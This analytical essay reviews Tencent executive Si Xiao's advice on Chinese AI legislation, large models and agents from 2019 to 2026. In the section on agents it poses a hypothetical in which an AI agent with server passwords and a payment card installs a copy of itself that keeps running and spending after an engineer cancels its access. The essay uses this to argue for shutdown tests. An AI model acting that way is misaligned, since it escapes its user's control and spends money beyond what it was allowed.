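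The article does support the narrower claim that profit and social value sometimes coincide and that digital services can make this happen more often. When the two conflict, a company that alone puts social value first will lose business to less scrupulous rivals, and the usual remedy is a law that imposes the same cost on all of them. Si had made binding rules central to his 2019 essay, but in 2021 he asked governments, companies and non-profits to cooperate and did not discuss what should happen when a company finds cooperation too expensive.

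## Advice on AI law and large models, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Si was writing about large models (大模型), AI models that are trained on very large amounts of data and can handle many different tasks. His most detailed known advice on them is in his article in the September 2024 *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, part of a series on the role of companies in scientific innovation. Most of the article's eight pages present Tencent's own models and products, and the policy advice takes up less than a page at the end.

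The main product is Hunyuan (混元), Tencent's family of models. Si wrote that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in Chinese, without naming the test. He also cited an August 2024 ranking of models that handle both images and text, in which Hunyuan came first among Chinese models and just behind GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of those he named. At least one of his other figures, more than 100 billion calls to Hunyuan a day, looks wrong because it would mean about 70 calls for every person in China. He may have meant tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

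### Support for companies, data and applications

Si's first recommendation is that the state support leading model companies and give them priority for datasets and computing power. Smaller companies would get a package of cloud computing, data, models, software and training. Tencent could gain from both measures, as a leading model company and as a seller of cloud services. Si repeats a rumour that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. There is still a case for concentrating resources, because if China divided a limited supply of chips among many companies, none might have enough. But Si does not say who would choose the leaders or how a better newcomer could replace one.

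The second recommendation covers data, talent and computing power, though Si proposed no specific measure for computing power. He wanted the government to publish more of its data in machine-readable form and to consider a national collection of public texts for training. He proposed a "technology green card" to help foreign experts settle in China. Si, a copyright lawyer, also wanted to pool copyrighted material for AI developers, but did not say whether authors would have to consent or would be paid.

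Whether training on a book without permission infringes its copyright is still an open question. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Bureau asked for comments on draft data rules that would bar AI companies from infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright, according to the news site Sina (2026). That ban does not by itself settle whether such training counts as infringement.

Si's third recommendation is to concentrate on models for particular industries, such as medicine or finance. He believed demand was moving from the public to businesses. He cited the first fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, in June 2023, and the rise in its business users from 150,000 in January 2024 to over 600,000 in April. One month's fall is weak evidence that the public had lost interest. The advice also followed existing policy, since by Si's account more than ten provinces and cities were already promoting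 such uses. The government plans to deepen this "AI Plus" policy between 2026 and 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), but this doesn't show that Si influenced it.

### The case for a "development law"

The fourth recommendation is the most controversial. Si wanted China's AI law to be a "development law" (发展法), whose main purpose is to promote the technology. The law should help Chinese companies master core technologies that foreigners could otherwise cut off, and encourage them to launch products quickly. He thought enforcing existing legislation on content, data security and related matters was enough for safety. He wanted legislators to add no new requirements for entering the industry, and to consult the industry fully so that companies know what to expect.

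Si did not explain why existing rules are enough, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. A chatbot can do harm through what it produces, such as illegal or false text, or through the data it uses, such as medical records. China already had laws on data security and personal information. Its rules on generative AI, brought in on 15 August 2023, built on existing laws, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) explains. A licence on top of these would delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. It might also hurt start-ups more than Tencent, which can more easily wait, so self-interest alone does not explain Si's opposition to new thresholds. If one use of AI turns out to need more rules, the authorities can write them for that use.

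Chinese regulation has often worked this way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, describe how the rules for self-driving cars and financial AI developed from local experiments into national standards. In August 2026 the national legislature reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

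The new chapter supports the case for regulating AI one use at a time. But it weakens the claim that existing rules are enough, because legislators would hardly need it if they were. Si himself had proposed a new insurance scheme for the same cars in his 2017 article.

### An agent that keeps running

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. Ma Jun's *“端侧智能体”将走向何方* (2026) reports that from February 2026 users could tell the Chinese agent Qianwen to order milk tea for them. Tencent already had an agent business when Si wrote his article, which advertises Yuanqi (元器), a platform where users build agents and release them on QQ, WeChat's customer service channel and Tencent Cloud.

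Suppose a retailer asks an agent to reduce its computing costs and gives it server passwords and a company payment card. The agent rents cheaper servers, moves the retailer's software there and installs a copy of itself to manage them. An engineer notices and cancels the agent's passwords, but the copy keeps running on the rented servers and spending money.

The agent has published nothing, so rules on content hardly matter. If no data has leaked, rules on data security may not help much either. Contract and tort law can determine who pays, but only after the damage. None of these rules clearly requires the developer to check before release that a user can stop the agent, or to report cases where the user could not.

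Si could reply that he did not limit existing law to content and data, and that cybersecurity law may fill the gap. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Guangming Daily* article in which Professor Zou Zugeng looks to cybersecurity law to keep AI development sound. That would be a good answer if the agent had broken into someone else's computer, but in this example the agent used passwords and a card that the retailer had given it.

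Existing law therefore probably leaves a gap. A shutdown test that developers had to pass before selling an agent would be a new entry threshold, which Si advised against. In May 2026 nearly 80 scholars, practitioners and industry representatives met at Shenzhen University, in Tencent's home city, to discuss the safety and regulation of agents, according to SZU School of Law's *A Deep Dialogue on AI Agent Governance* (2026).

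### Value alignment and future risks

The fifth recommendation is a partial answer. Si called for technical and management measures to support value alignment (价值对齐), which means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. He also wanted policy guidelines, standards and technical specifications for it. A well-aligned agent would have stopped when the engineer cancelled its passwords, because the retailer plainly wanted it to stop.

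Si did not say whose values a model should follow when people disagree, or how to measure alignment. His stated purpose was to promote the use of responsible, safe and trustworthy models, so he seems to have valued alignment at least partly as a condition for wider adoption. It is also unclear whether the standards would be binding. A standard that every model had to meet before release would conflict with his fourth recommendation, while a voluntary one would depend on developers' goodwill.

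In the same recommendation, Si asked readers to focus on the present and avoid "blindly magnifying" (盲目放大) possible future risks. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, a 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, similarly warns that "risk anxiety" can lead legislators to treat all AI alike and ignore differences in stage of development, ability and use. It attributes many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and how intelligent it is. An agent with a payment card and poor judgement is a good example of this mismatch, so one can reject general alarm about AI and still want rules for agents.

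Si's advice also has a timing problem. A legislator who waits until a risk is present may have to write the rules after the product is in general use. Agents were a small part of Si's 2024 article, and less than two years later people were using them to buy drinks. Some Chinese scholars now look much further ahead. In July 2026 Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) on risk and ethics in an age of superintelligence. Its expert advisers include Cao Jianfeng, Si's co-author in 2017, though advisers may not agree with everything in the report.

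### From the 2019 essay to the 2024 article

In a 2019 essay for an international audience, Si expected new laws for AI and wanted human beings always to be in charge. China had few rules specific to AI at the time. When he advised legislators in 2024 to rely on existing law, he was taking part in a different debate, though the advice looks like a reversal. By then some of the new law he had expected was in force and legal scholars were circulating complete drafts of an AI law, so his position was less radical than it would have been five years earlier.

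Si had argued in 2019 that fear should not stop people from developing AI, and in 2024 this became his main point.

Neither explanation covers everything, because the 2024 article, unlike the 2019 essay, leaves no room for new binding safety rules and does not mention human control. Si changed his view on this point, or at least his public advice, and did not explain why. He may have thought the 2023 rules were enough. But he was also a vice president of Tencent, writing while scholars were proposing new duties for companies like his.

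### Scholars who want a comprehensive law

Many Chinese legal scholars wanted to go further than Si on AI legislation. In 2024 a Beihang University journal published *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a forum on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible, with contributions by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues. The editors wrote that most scholars supported faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims and rules. The opening contribution gives safety and development equal weight, on the grounds that the two belong together and that AI should benefit humanity.

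Two members of the forum also helped draft a complete law. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang and Yang set out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. The draft also covers supervision and penalties and gives special attention to "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). A general law of this kind could let the retailer in the example hold somebody responsible without waiting for a special law on agents.

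The draft would help the industry by letting developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases and by protecting content that people create with AI. Si was also not alone in wanting a law that promotes AI. MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* reports that a prominent scholar wanted a law that would promote AI, not only regulate it. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, also called for legislation to promote the healthy development of AI, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). The disagreement is over whether such a law should also create new safety duties.

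Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, suggest a compromise in which a general law sets a clear minimum of safety and specific rules are stricter or looser depending on how people use a system. They warn that treating everything as a security problem would hold back innovation. This seems a better answer than Si's. The minimum could require that users be able to shut down any agent, while a shopping assistant would need no licence.

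### Where legislation stands in late 2026

China had no national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* by the news outlet Caixin (2026). The government had announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up the law itself, the technology site IT之家 reported.

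On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, gave a fuller outline. According to Caixin, Wang said China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, together with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It would also set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. Si would probably welcome the measures on data and computing power, but the plan goes well beyond enforcing the rules that existed in 2024. Neither official is reported to have given a date for a bill.

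Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted several laws, none of them a general AI law. It also ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Local governments are legislating on AI in the meantime, which the magazine *Liaowang* describes in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) as a trial run for future safety rules. For now, China still regulates AI largely as Si recommended, through existing laws and rules for particular uses, but the government has said it wants more than these.

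### Jobs, organisations and the Hong Kong forum

Si's known public appearances in 2025 and 2026 add little to what is known of his views on AI law. On 6 August 2025 he signed an agreement on AI legal research with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which also planned to hold a joint forum on internet law with his institute, according to CUHK LAW (2025). The announcement does not quote him.

On 26 May 2026 Si gave a keynote speech at the AI & Society Forum in Hong Kong, which his institute organised with the law faculty of the University of Hong Kong. More than 300 people attended. His speech was titled "Individual Experience and Organizational Change in the AI Era", according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026). The faculty says the keynotes analysed how technology is changing work, but it does not quote Si or report his argument. In its own summary of the forum,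 the faculty concludes that society needs an "open, cautious, and collaborative attitude" to AI.

*From Super Individuals to Super Teams*, a research report on how AI changes organisations, was also released at the forum. HKU Faculty of Law does not say who wrote it, so its findings should not be attributed to Si. Speakers presented case studies from Laiye Technology, Workstream and WorkBuddy, a Tencent product. Tencent therefore had a commercial as well as a research interest in the subject.

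The report's title recalls Si's own 2024 description of people who use large models to become "super producers" (超级生产者) or even to run one-person companies. He also wrote that Hunyuan could help produce 90% of the original art for characters, scenes and maps at Tencent, and that AI could design more than 99% of its logos. He presented both figures as gains in productivity and did not discuss what would happen to the artists and designers. At the July 2026 government briefing, Jiang said that China must respond to AI's effects on employment and the distribution of income, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.
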